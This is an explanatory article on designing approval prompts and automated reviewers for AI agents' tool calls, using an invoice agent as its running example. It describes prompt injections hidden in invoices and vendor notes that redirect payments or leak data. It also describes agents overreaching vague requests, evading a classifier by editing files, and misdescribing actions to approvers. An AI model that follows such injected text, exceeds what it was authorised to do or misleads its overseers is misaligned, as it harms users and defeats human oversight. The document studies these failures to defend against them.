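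Default approval settings have changed quickly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents' safety features, describes Claude Code as asking before it runs commands or edits files. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. In an October 2026 update, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

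It also matters who can change the rules. According to the handbook, a project's settings file can't switch off Claude Code's permission checks. A session that finds a setting meant to do so starts in manual mode, so a stranger's repository can't disable the checks for everyone who downloads it. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, offers restricted, balanced and autonomous modes for agents. Its documentation warns that an agent's author can make autonomous the default, so that new sessions run every tool call without a prompt. It advises users to review other people's configurations before using them or to set their own minimum level.

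Some of Anthropic's customers have added rules that resemble the four-way procedure. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, refuse recursive deletes outright. A manager at Garner Health configured the classifier not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at the software company Gusto checks each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so they are weak evidence of how well it works. But the exceptions are informative because they come from satisfied users who still don't rely on auto mode for these actions.

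### An attention budget

Suppose a company's agents make 200 calls a day and its rules send all of them to the same person for approval. At 15 seconds per call, that person spends 50 minutes a day reviewing them. If the rules send only five, the reviews take 75 seconds.

Few people will review prompts for 50 minutes a day, so the time per prompt shrinks. An approver with ten minutes a day for 200 calls has three seconds for each, which is enough to read a payee's name. If only five calls need approval, the same ten minutes allows two minutes for each, which is enough to open the supplier's record and compare account numbers. Before auto mode, an engineer at Nuro built a filter that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. A filter like that would leave 20 of the 200 calls to review, which would take five minutes at 15 seconds each.

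The budget applies to each person, across all the agents they oversee. Five prompts a day from one agent is a light load, but a person overseeing ten such agents gets 50. An attacker who can make an agent produce many harmless requests can also use up the budget before the harmful one arrives. When the budget runs out, the remaining calls should wait.

A rough calculation helps to set the value limit. Let *p* be the chance that a call of a certain kind is harmful, *c* the catch rate, *L* the loss if it goes through and *k* the cost of asking. A prompt is worth its cost if:

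*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

At a wage of £30 an hour, 15 seconds of a person's time costs 12.5p. If people catch 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and one in 10,000 payments to an account on file is harmful, asking is worth the cost for payments above about £9,200. That is close to the company's £10,000 limit. If one in 100 payments to an unknown account is harmful, the threshold drops to about £92. Both probabilities are invented, but the calculation shows why the limit should be much lower for an unfamiliar destination, and why even a poor catch rate can justify a prompt when the loss is large. The calculation also assumes that the catch rate is fixed. If each extra prompt makes people a little less careful with the rest, the true cost of asking is higher than 12.5p.

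The known studies do not show how well people review actions when prompts are rare. Anthropic and Yan each tested people in single sessions, and neither followed someone who gets five prompts a day for months. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires, using 125 selected actions and language models in place of human judges, and names a study with real reviewers as the next step. Rare prompts might keep people alert, or they might lead people to assume that a filter has already dealt with anything dangerous. The argument for a small budget is that it leaves more time for each decision, but nobody has yet shown that people use that time to check.

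### Approving a plan or each step

An agent can also ask for approval once, by presenting a plan before it starts. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. A plan shows the whole approach in ordinary language while the user still remembers what they wanted, so it is a good place to catch overreach. If the invoice agent's plan includes "delete duplicate invoices", the approver can remove that step before the agent tries to delete anything.

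A plan cannot show a wrong parameter that the agent chooses later. Suppose the approver accepts a plan to open the new invoices, match them to orders and pay the ones that match. The plan contains no account numbers because the agent has not opened the invoices yet. The agent then reads Northfield's file and takes the account ending 9032 from the hidden text. The payment it proposes fits the plan. If the host program treated approval of the plan as approval of every step, the money would go to the attacker.

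One advantage of early approval here is that the agent writes the plan before it reads the attacker's text. The host program can keep the approved plan and send any later call outside it to the automated reviewer. This would catch an unexpected email to a stranger but not a swapped account in a planned call.

A checkpoint during the task comes closer to what the invoice company needs. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, treats the timing of checkpoints as a scheduling problem. They compared their method with confirmation at the end of the task, where the user inspects only the finished result, because they had found this to be the dominant arrangement. According to Salerno and colleagues, the study's 48 participants preferred intermediate confirmation. This preference does not show that people caught more errors, but a check at the end is clearly too late for a bank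 transfer.

A sensible checkpoint for the invoice agent would come after it has read the invoices and filled in every parameter, but before it makes the first payment. The approver would then see the day's payments together, with their actual account numbers. Checking at the end suits work that people can reverse. Salerno and colleagues found that 52.3% of their respondents review an agent's work once it has finished, which is reasonable for unreleased code.

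### Standing permissions

Many approval dialogues include a "don't ask again" button, which creates a standing permission, a rule that lets later calls of the same kind run without a prompt. Such a rule can save attention, but only if it defines "the same kind" narrowly.

After a few weeks of routine payments, the approver at the invoice company might choose to always allow `pay_invoice`. The gate's other rules would still work, but payments would no longer go to a person for review, so the approver would get no prompt the next time an invoice contained a false account number. A safer rule would allow only payments to Northfield's account ending 4417, up to £10,000, and would expire after three months. A call to pay the account ending 9032 would still prompt the approver.

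Coding agents have the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allowed some shell commands automatically, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules that allow any program in a language such as Python at another 43%. The second kind is hardly narrower than the first, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start any other command. Allowing all Python programs therefore lets the agent do most of what would otherwise need approval.

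Auto mode suspends such broad rules, so the commands they cover go to the classifier. It keeps narrow rules, like permission to run a code formatter. The broad rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic admits that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete.

Yan suggests turning repeated decisions into narrow rules. If a user keeps approving messages to one person, the system could offer a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. The user would have to confirm the rule, in case the earlier approvals came from fatigue. Letting the system propose rules only for values it can compare with a trusted record would be safer still.

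### Rules that users write for themselves

Standing permissions come from clicks people make in the middle of a task. Letting people set their rules calmly in advance seems better, and Yan's study tested this. One group judged every action, and another judged only those that an automated check had not cleared. A third group of 35 people wrote their own rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

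| | Asked about every action | Automated check first | Rules written by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who judged every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated group, but that difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The agents completed nearly all of the necessary actions in every group.

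The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually approved the action when prompted. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and "allow" rules let through only 15. Some participants had said before the task that the agent should never take certain actions, but when 56 of those actions came up as prompts, they approved 24.

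It isn't clear why this group approved so readily. People who chose "never" for private information got no prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to more permissive participants. This could explain part of the 66.8%, but not the weak protection overall, because the 39.6% already includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. Yan's data aren't enough to tell, and participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

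Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison a little, but the gap was slightly larger among those who were originally randomized. The study's scope is a more important limit. Untrained people wrote four very broad rules for a day they knew little about, and their "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. A finance department's rule that the account number must match its records is different because it settles a specific question in advance.

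The automated check in Yan's study left every overreach action for a person to decide, and people still approved nearly half of them, so better sorting would not have solved the problem.

### What an automated reviewer receives

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Anthropic also removes tool results, because an attacker's text would arrive through them. A separate filter scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take over the agent.

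The classifier works in two stages. A quick check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, a slower check reasons about the same material. The instructions list more than twenty things to block, including destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, running untrusted code and skipping a review that other people rely on. The classifier also decides whether the user authorised the specific action. For example, "Cancel my job" does not authorise the agent to cancel a job it picked because the name looked similar.

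When the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Leaving out tool results protects the classifier from injected text but also removes evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that if the agent names a job the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. With the Northfield payment, the classifier would see only a request to pay the invoices and a call containing an account number. Nothing would look wrong without the invoice or the supplier's record to compare against.

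An automated reviewer for payments has to get the account on file from a source the agent cannot change. Anthropic has done something similar for code. Its classifier can now check whether an upload's destination is public or private, and it receives information on which unsaved work a command would discard.

### How well automated reviewers perform

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers compared the classifier with people on obviously dangerous commands. A harder test uses 52 overreaching actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, which someone had refused at the time or flagged later. The classifier let 17% through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

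Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, and found it in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The result is valuable because it comes from real tasks, but users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing. The percentages also depend on which sessions were flagged. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

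Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and sharing those that succeeded. Anthropic used them to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this figure includes the attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the results on unseen attacks are better evidence that the improvement carried over to new cases.

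Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tested resistance to prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even without auto mode or any other added safeguard, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test shows little about how much the classifier helps. The effect of automated review is easier to see in OpenAI's competing product, where the success rate of attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 19.03% to 5.83% with an automated reviewer.

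The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and a determined attacker would tune them against the current one. Repeating a scenario ten times adds less information than testing ten new scenarios. With 72 scenarios and no successful attacks, a true success rate of up to about 4% remains plausible. Willison (2026), a programmer who has long warned about attacks on coding agents, asks for more independent confirmation and suggests testing with a malicious software package that contains its own instructions.

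An independent test of a different weakness gave a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the request were not. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected things the user had not authorised it to change. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81.0%.

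Part of the problem was that auto mode does not send edits to files inside the project to the classifier, and the agent made such an edit in 51 of the 115 cases. For example, the classifier could block a command to cancel someone else's job, but the agent could remove the same job by editing the file that listed it. The classifier allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that did reach it and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

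Ji and colleagues deliberately made these tasks hard by placing permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they state that their figure should not be compared with Anthropic's 17%. One group of tasks, deleting old stored files, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that group, the overall miss rate falls to about 64%. The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic announced its later improvements. Nobody has tested people on the same tasks, so the results don't show whether a human approver would do better.

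The results are more consistent than the headline numbers suggest. Anthropic's account of its misses and Ji and colleagues' test both point to difficulty judging how much a vague request covers. The injection tests hardly measure this, because an attacker's goal is usually far from anything the user asked for. A company that relies on an automated reviewer should have the agent ask which jobs or files the user means before it proposes to change them. The company should also stop treating edits as safe when a file controls something live, such as a list of pending payments. The three-tier scheme would let the invoice agent change an account number in that list without review, even if every call to `pay_invoice` went to a person.

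## What the dialogue must show for payments, deletions, messages and commands

Approvers often look only at the approval dialogue before they answer. It should show any detail that would differ between the action the user intended and a manipulated one, provided the approver can check that detail in a few seconds.

In the Northfield payment, the payee's name fails this test because it is the same whether the money goes to the supplier or to the attacker. The agent's explanation also fails, since an agent that has followed hidden text will usually still describe the payment as routine. The account number differs, but it passes only if the dialogue also shows the account on file. The name still helps the approver identify which payment they are judging.

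People are good at spotting a changed value when they know the right one. In the user study for *IntegriScreen* (2020), a prototype that protects web forms on compromised computers, participants entered a recipient's name, bank account number and amount while the experimenters simulated tampering. Although nobody had warned them about attacks, they detected 51 of 56 attempts (91.1%). When the interface marked the field that had changed, every participant corrected it. Unlike these participants, an approver hasn't just entered the values, so the dialogue has to supply the right value for comparison.

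### How much the choice of details matters

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared four approval dialogues in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each dialogue. Each person judged 12 proposed actions, six of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

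The simplest dialogue gave a short description of the action, and another added the exact parameters. The remaining two also included the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done so far. One of these listed the agent's steps in time order. The other linked the relevant steps to the pending action in a short statement, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

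| Dialogue | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, linked to the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the benefit of rearranging them is less certain. After adjustment, the linked version lowered the rate of bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase. People also refused slightly more legitimate requests as the dialogues grew, so part of the improvement may reflect general caution.

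Half of the requests in this study were bad, far more than a real approver would see. Its percentages therefore do not predict how many bad requests people would catch at work, where habituation would probably lower the rate. The study still suggests that a bare description leaves out facts people would have used. Even with the best dialogue, participants approved almost a quarter of the bad requests.

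### The fields for each kind of action

In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky recommends showing the target system, the recipient, the exact change, the affected records, the money or data at stake and the consequences. This list is a reasonable start for any action, but payments, deletions, messages and commands go wrong in different ways.

| Action | Show | For comparison, show |
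|---|---|---|
| Payment | Payee, full account number, amount, currency | Account on file and when it last changed, invoice total |
| Deletion | Actual targets, number of items, examples | What the user asked to delete, latest backup |
| Message or sharing | Every recipient, attachments, resulting access | Which recipients are outside the company, who has access now |
| Command | Exact command, effects on files, network and privileges | The task and folder the user named |

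For a payment, the dialogue should identify the payee by its entry in the company's supplier records, because an invoice can carry any name. It should show the full account number and sort code, since two accounts can end in the same four digits. The amount should appear beside the invoice total or order value. In the refund dispute from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, showing the order record's figure beside the proposed refund would have exposed the problem. Currency should have its own field because a company that pays £4,860 for a $4,860 invoice overpays even though the digits match. The dialogue should also show the invoice number and the date of any earlier payment for it, so that the approver can spot duplicates.

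The dialogue must show when the supplier's record was last changed and who changed it. If someone fraudulently changed Northfield's account details this morning, a payment to the new account will match the record and look normal. An entry such as "on file since March 2021" is good evidence for the account, but the approver has reason to stop if it reads "changed today by the invoice agent".

Before asking for approval of a deletion, the host program has to work out exactly what would be deleted. A pattern such as `drafts/*`, a shortcut to another folder or a variable in a script can cover far more than its text suggests. The dialogue should show the number of items as a quick check, because someone who expects to delete about 40 drafts will question a prompt for 1,284 files. The example files it lists should include the newest, the largest and any opened recently. The first three in alphabetical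 order are a poor sample, and some participants in the HAT-Lab study trusted a whole list after checking only its first few items.

The dialogue should also state whether a backup exists, when the company made it and whether it covers these files. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners consider whether they can undo an action, and recommend that permission prompts show whether they can and how. One interviewee, who had once seen an agent ask to delete the C drive, relied on backups and version control and preferred to carry out justified deletions personally.

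For a message, the dialogue should expand every mailing list and include Bcc recipients. It should show full addresses, because anyone can set a display name to "Accounts", and it should mark addresses outside the company. Attachments need a description of their contents as well as a file name, as the auditor example shows. The approver also needs access to the full message text, since an agent can leak a figure in the body without attaching anything.

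When an agent shares a file, the dialogue should state how access will change. "Anyone with the link can edit; today only 4 people can view" is easier to judge than `access=public`. If the agent shares a folder, the count should cover everything inside, including files added later.

For a command, the approver needs to know which files it changes, which outside addresses it contacts and whether it runs with administrator rights or reads passwords. A trial run, like those in the Caper system, can supply much of this. The approver should still be able to see the exact command, because a summary can be wrong or incomplete. If the command downloads and runs a script that nobody has examined, the effects line should read "unknown". Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that reports missing evidence separately from a violation, so that missing evidence is not mistaken for a clean result.

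### Comparing the call with the request, the past and the source

Some of these fields need a reference before they mean anything. Three comparisons supply one, and each exposes a different kind of problem.

Approvers can best catch overreach by comparing the call with the user's own words. The host program should store the request when the user makes it and quote it exactly, with the user's name and the time. The agent's summary would be a poor substitute because the agent may have misunderstood the request or adopted an attacker's version of it.

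Software can do part of this comparison. The system in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to turn the request into a list of what the user authorised, such as the action, recipients, file paths and dates. It then makes a decision about each parameter and can ask the user to confirm. The list can be wrong, which is another reason to quote the original request. No comparison is possible if the user never specified the value, and few people include the account number when they ask for an invoice to be paid.

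Comparing the call with past behaviour helps in that case. Suppose the company has paid Northfield 31 times, always to the account ending 4417. A payment to any other account is then unusual, even though the request never mentioned an account. Similarly, the dialogue could show that nobody has ever shared a certain folder outside the company. But a new supplier has no history, and a manipulated value within the normal range passes unnoticed. Honest suppliers also change banks, so a different account is a reason to phone Northfield, not proof of fraud.

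The third comparison is between each value and its source. The account ending 9032 came from text in an invoice file. A document can be a proper source for one parameter but not for another. The company can accept Northfield's invoice as the source for the amount and invoice number, but only the company's own supplier records should determine the account.

Wang and colleagues built this principle into an automatic defence called AuthorityFlow. Before AuthorityFlow evaluates any proposed value, a language model uses the user's request and the tool descriptions to determine which sources may settle which facts. AuthorityFlow then traces each value in a proposed call to its source and checks whether that source supports the value and has the authority to set it. The hidden text in the Northfield invoice would pass the check for support because it contains the account ending 9032, but it would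 fail the check for authority.

With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, AuthorityFlow cut the success rate of attacks from 93.06% to 9.03%. With its authority check removed, 62.50% of attacks succeeded. AuthorityFlow also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 90.28% to 82.64%. Blocking a bad value does not supply the right one, so under attack the agent completed only 27.08% of users' tasks with AuthorityFlow alone, and 58.33% when a further step repaired the blocked calls. A dialogue that shows the account on file gives the approver what they need to make the same repair.

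### Recording where a value came from

To show provenance, the host program has to label every piece of text as it enters the agent's context. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a procedure for tracing a parameter back to these labels. In slightly simplified form, the program takes the first step that applies:

1. If the value exactly matches something the user typed or a trusted constant, record that source.
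2. If it exactly matches a field in an earlier tool result, record that field's source.
3. If it clearly derives from known values, as a total does, record all of their sources.
4. If the source is unclear and the parameter carries authority, as a recipient does, mark the value as low trust.
5. Otherwise, ask a language model to classify the source, and mark the value as low trust if the model is unsure.

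The number ending 9032 in the Northfield payment matches text in the invoice file but nothing the user typed, so step 2 records the invoice as its source.

Three practices make these records more reliable. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* removes invisible characters and handles lookalike letters before comparing values, because either could make an exact match fail. It also gives a list the label of its least trusted item, so one address from a stranger's email makes the whole recipient list untrusted. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) labels any source it cannot identify "unknown" and treats it as hostile.

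The label should also be specific. *PIPES* (2026) instructs its model to name the most precise source available rather than the inbox, web page or file that contains it. In an approval dialogue, "from an email sent by an address you have not dealt with before" gives the approver much more information than "from your inbox".

Exact matching works well for account numbers because agents normally copy them digit for digit and they are too long to match by chance. It is less reliable for a value like "500", which could appear in the user's request as a budget and in an attacker's document as a transfer amount. The program would then attribute the value to the wrong source. AuthorityFlow reduces this risk by also tracing the intermediate facts that led to the value.

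Tracking becomes much harder once the model has rewritten something. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe three ways in which the trail can break:

- The model paraphrases the source. In their example, hidden text on a web page makes a research agent include a confidential patient note in a memo, reworded so that no phrase from the original survives.
- The source changes what the agent decides to do without supplying any of the text in the call. A poisoned search result, for example, makes an agent send its findings to an outside address when it would normally have run code.
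- The agent stores information in memory and uses it days later, when the original label may be gone.

The NeuroTaint system looks for similar meaning as well as matching text. It also tests whether the agent would still have acted if the suspect source had been neutral. On 400 scenarios built by its own researchers, it scored 0.928 on a measure that combines missed connections and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. An earlier system scored 0.522. But NeuroTaint examines logs after the agent has finished, so this result does not show that it could supply a provenance line while a payment waits for approval.

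Hossain and colleagues take a more cautious approach to files. When an agent writes a new file, their monitor treats it as possibly containing information from every input the agent used. This catches a spreadsheet built from confidential rows even if the agent has reworded them, but it can also label a harmless summary as sensitive. In a scripted test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases. Its detection rate for violations that involved earlier steps fell from 86.2% with full records to 63.8% when some records were missing.

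The company can avoid part of the problem by not having the model write sensitive values. The agent could pass a supplier number and an invoice number, and the host program could look up the account. The hidden text would then have no account parameter to change, although it could still make the agent choose the wrong supplier. For values the model has to write, such as the text of an email, the dialogue should show that the agent wrote them and list the documents it had read.

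### A poor and a good dialogue

A typical dialogue for the Northfield payment might read:

```
The agent wants to use: pay_invoice
Pay Northfield Paper £4,860?
"This is the invoice you asked me to pay."
```

Every line would be the same if the account were correct. A better dialogue, which the host program builds from the actual call, would read:

```
Payment to an account that is not on file

Pay to:    00-33-44  5538 9032
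           Source: text in invoice NP-0347.pdf
On file:   00-11-22  3162 4417
           Unchanged since March 2021, used for 31 payments
Payee:     Northfield Paper, supplier 014
Amount:    4,860.00 pounds sterling (invoice total: 4,860.00)
Request:   "Pay the Northfield invoice." (Priya, 09:12)
```

The "On file" line reveals the problem by showing a different account number directly below the one in the call. The source line shows why the difference matters. Opening the invoice might not help the approver, because the replacement account is in text a person cannot see. The dialogue should therefore advise them to phone Northfield on the number in the supplier record.

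In the deletion example, a user asks the agent to delete the folder `catalogue/drafts`, and the agent mistakenly proposes to delete the folder above it. A poor dialogue would read:

```
The agent wants to run a command.
Delete old catalogue files?
"These drafts are no longer needed."
```

A better one would read:

```
Permanent deletion of a folder

Request:   "Delete the folder catalogue/drafts." (Tom, 14:05)
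Target:    catalogue/
Contains:  1,284 files in 16 folders
           (catalogue/drafts contains 37 files)
Includes:  final-print.pdf, opened today
           photo-licences.xlsx, opened yesterday
Backup:    2 September; 212 files are newer
Command:   rm -r catalogue/
```

Here the approver can spot the error by comparing the "Target" line with the request just above. If they miss the shorter path, they may still notice the count of 1,284 files. The backup line shows that a mistake would permanently destroy the current versions of 212 files, though it does not show that the deletion is wrong.

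### Bank checks on the payee's name

Banks already use a similar comparison. The UK's Confirmation of Payee service compares the recipient's name with the account details when someone starts a transfer, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Compliance report on Specific Direction 17* (2025). *Thought piece from Kate Fitzgerald* reports that more than 300 firms have adopted the service and that it covers over 99% of transactions on the UK's Faster Payments and CHAPS systems.

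The EU has a similar service called Verification of Payee. According to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025), the payer's bank asks the payee's bank to check the name, and the result is "match", "close match", "no match" or "verification not possible". For a close match, the payer also sees the name registered to the account.

If the account ending 9032 belonged to an unrelated person, such a check would probably return "no match" for Northfield Paper. The host program could run the check before showing the dialogue and include the result in it. Hidden text in an invoice could not change the result, because it would come from a bank. But an attacker who had opened an account under a similar business name might get a close match, or even a full one.

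Name checks appear to prevent misdirected payments more clearly than they prevent fraud. In the UK, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) reports fewer accidental payments to the wrong account and "some evidence" of an effect on certain scams. In the Netherlands, fraud fell by 81% and misdirected payments by 67%, according to RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee*, but the article relays a case for name checks made by Tietoevry Banking, a technology supplier. Eftsure's *A name check at payment is the floor, not the finish line* cites a manager at EBA Clearing, a European payments company, whose own statistics show no significant reduction in fraud. However, Eftsure is also a vendor, and fraud could have risen more without the check.

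Other figures do not settle whether name checks reduce fraud losses. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, counted 57.4 million verifications in its service's first five months and found in a survey that the public had benefited, but the number of checks does not show how much fraud they stopped. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) examined UK rules on reimbursing victims and publishing banks' fraud data, but did not cover Confirmation of Payee, the UK's name-checking service.

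A name check does not establish whether the payer should be sending the money at all. The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority (EBA) jointly reported that customers bore about 85% of losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024, mainly because scammers tricked them into making the payment. A victim who believes the scammer may enter the scammer's real name and get a perfect match.

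False alarms are another limit. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* cites figures from a service used by most French banks, where 80% of 180 million transactions in the first month produced a match or partial match. Most of the other 36 million or so were presumably honest payments with a misspelt or unfamiliar name. The new checks had little effect on the number of transfers, so many people seem to have continued despite a warning. Comparing account numbers with the company's own records should cause fewer false alarms, because it doesn't depend on how someone spells a name.

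### Why adding more detail can fail

Extra facts helped Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, but people often do not read a full record of what an agent did. Of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 42.1% said they sometimes skip or shorten their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The researchers recommend making the important parts easier to find.

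Grouping and highlighting the details may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The first study examined how people used the existing display. Participants ran three tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task were wrong. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. People found the record of the agent's work long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final result.

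The second study tested three shorter displays of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took the longest. Each display was used with different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Several participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of sensible steps could easily encourage this mistake.

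For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record. Participants could click a requirement to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
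| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider meaningful. People found errors about 40 seconds faster, although with so few participants the true difference could be zero. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right.

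The researchers suggest that the green ticks on the checklist may have added to this confidence. They prepared the checklist by hand but followed the agent's account of its work, so a requirement got a tick if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

These studies asked people to judge finished answers, and many participants used the browser to redo the work, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. An approver with a pending payment has a narrower question to answer and less time. Another important difference is that Hossain and colleagues' dialogues took their facts from a record outside the agent's control and never labelled an action as safe or unsafe.

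For the Northfield payment, green ticks beside the known supplier, genuine invoice and correct amount would be accurate, but they could still persuade the approver to accept the false account. The dialogue can show the amount and payee as plain text and should highlight the mismatched account number.

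## Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

The improved Northfield dialogue protects the company only if every line in it comes from the actual call and that same call reaches the bank. The host program has to guarantee both, because the agent that proposed the payment may be following an attacker's instructions.

### Why the agent should not describe its own action

An agent's explanation is weak evidence of what a tool call will do, because the same model writes both and one error can distort both. Researchers have shown that when an approval dialogue relies on such an explanation, attackers can make it misdescribe the action. Weng (2026) notes in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that the vendors who received this finding treated the attack as outside the threats their products are meant to resist.

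Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, measured how much the source of the text in an approval dialogue matters. They tested a browser agent on 13 tasks that contained an attack and 11 ordinary ones. With no approval step, 78% of attacks succeeded. An ordinary dialogue, which took its wording from the label on the web page's own button, lowered this only to 72%. When a program outside the page's control instead displayed the payee and amount it read from the form itself, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed 78% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 80% with no approval step. But the approver was a script that refused every action the display marked as high risk, so the result shows that the system exposed or stopped every attack the agent attempted, not that people would have refused them.

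*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) used 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw an approval dialogue that a separate program had built from the call. For several kinds of attack, the agent's description contained no trace of the problem, so no model refused, and a careful person could not have done better. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the fuller dialogue, but none when they saw only the description. In most of those refusals, the models cited placeholder text that the researchers had used in place of real messages. Excluding those cases, the figure would be about 2%.

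Accurate details may not help if the agent's explanation appears beside them. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believes the agent's text whenever it is on the screen, and 54% of attacks succeeded even though the dialogue was accurate. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. Removing it made almost no difference for the 15 language models. Nobody has run the comparison with people, so the safer choice is to leave the explanation out or collapse it under a label identifying it as the agent's.

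### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

Weng gives the name Consent Integrity to the property that an approval dialogue should have. It consists of four conditions:

1. **Truthful rendering.** A trusted program builds the dialogue from the real action and takes nothing from the agent's description.
2. **Faithfulness.** The dialogue includes every fact about the action that matters for security, such as where it sends data, whether it runs downloaded code and whether it destroys anything for good.
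3. **Trusted path.** The approver sees the dialogue and answers it in a place where the agent cannot draw, cover anything up or give the answer itself.
4. **Binding to execution.** No other action can run under the approval.

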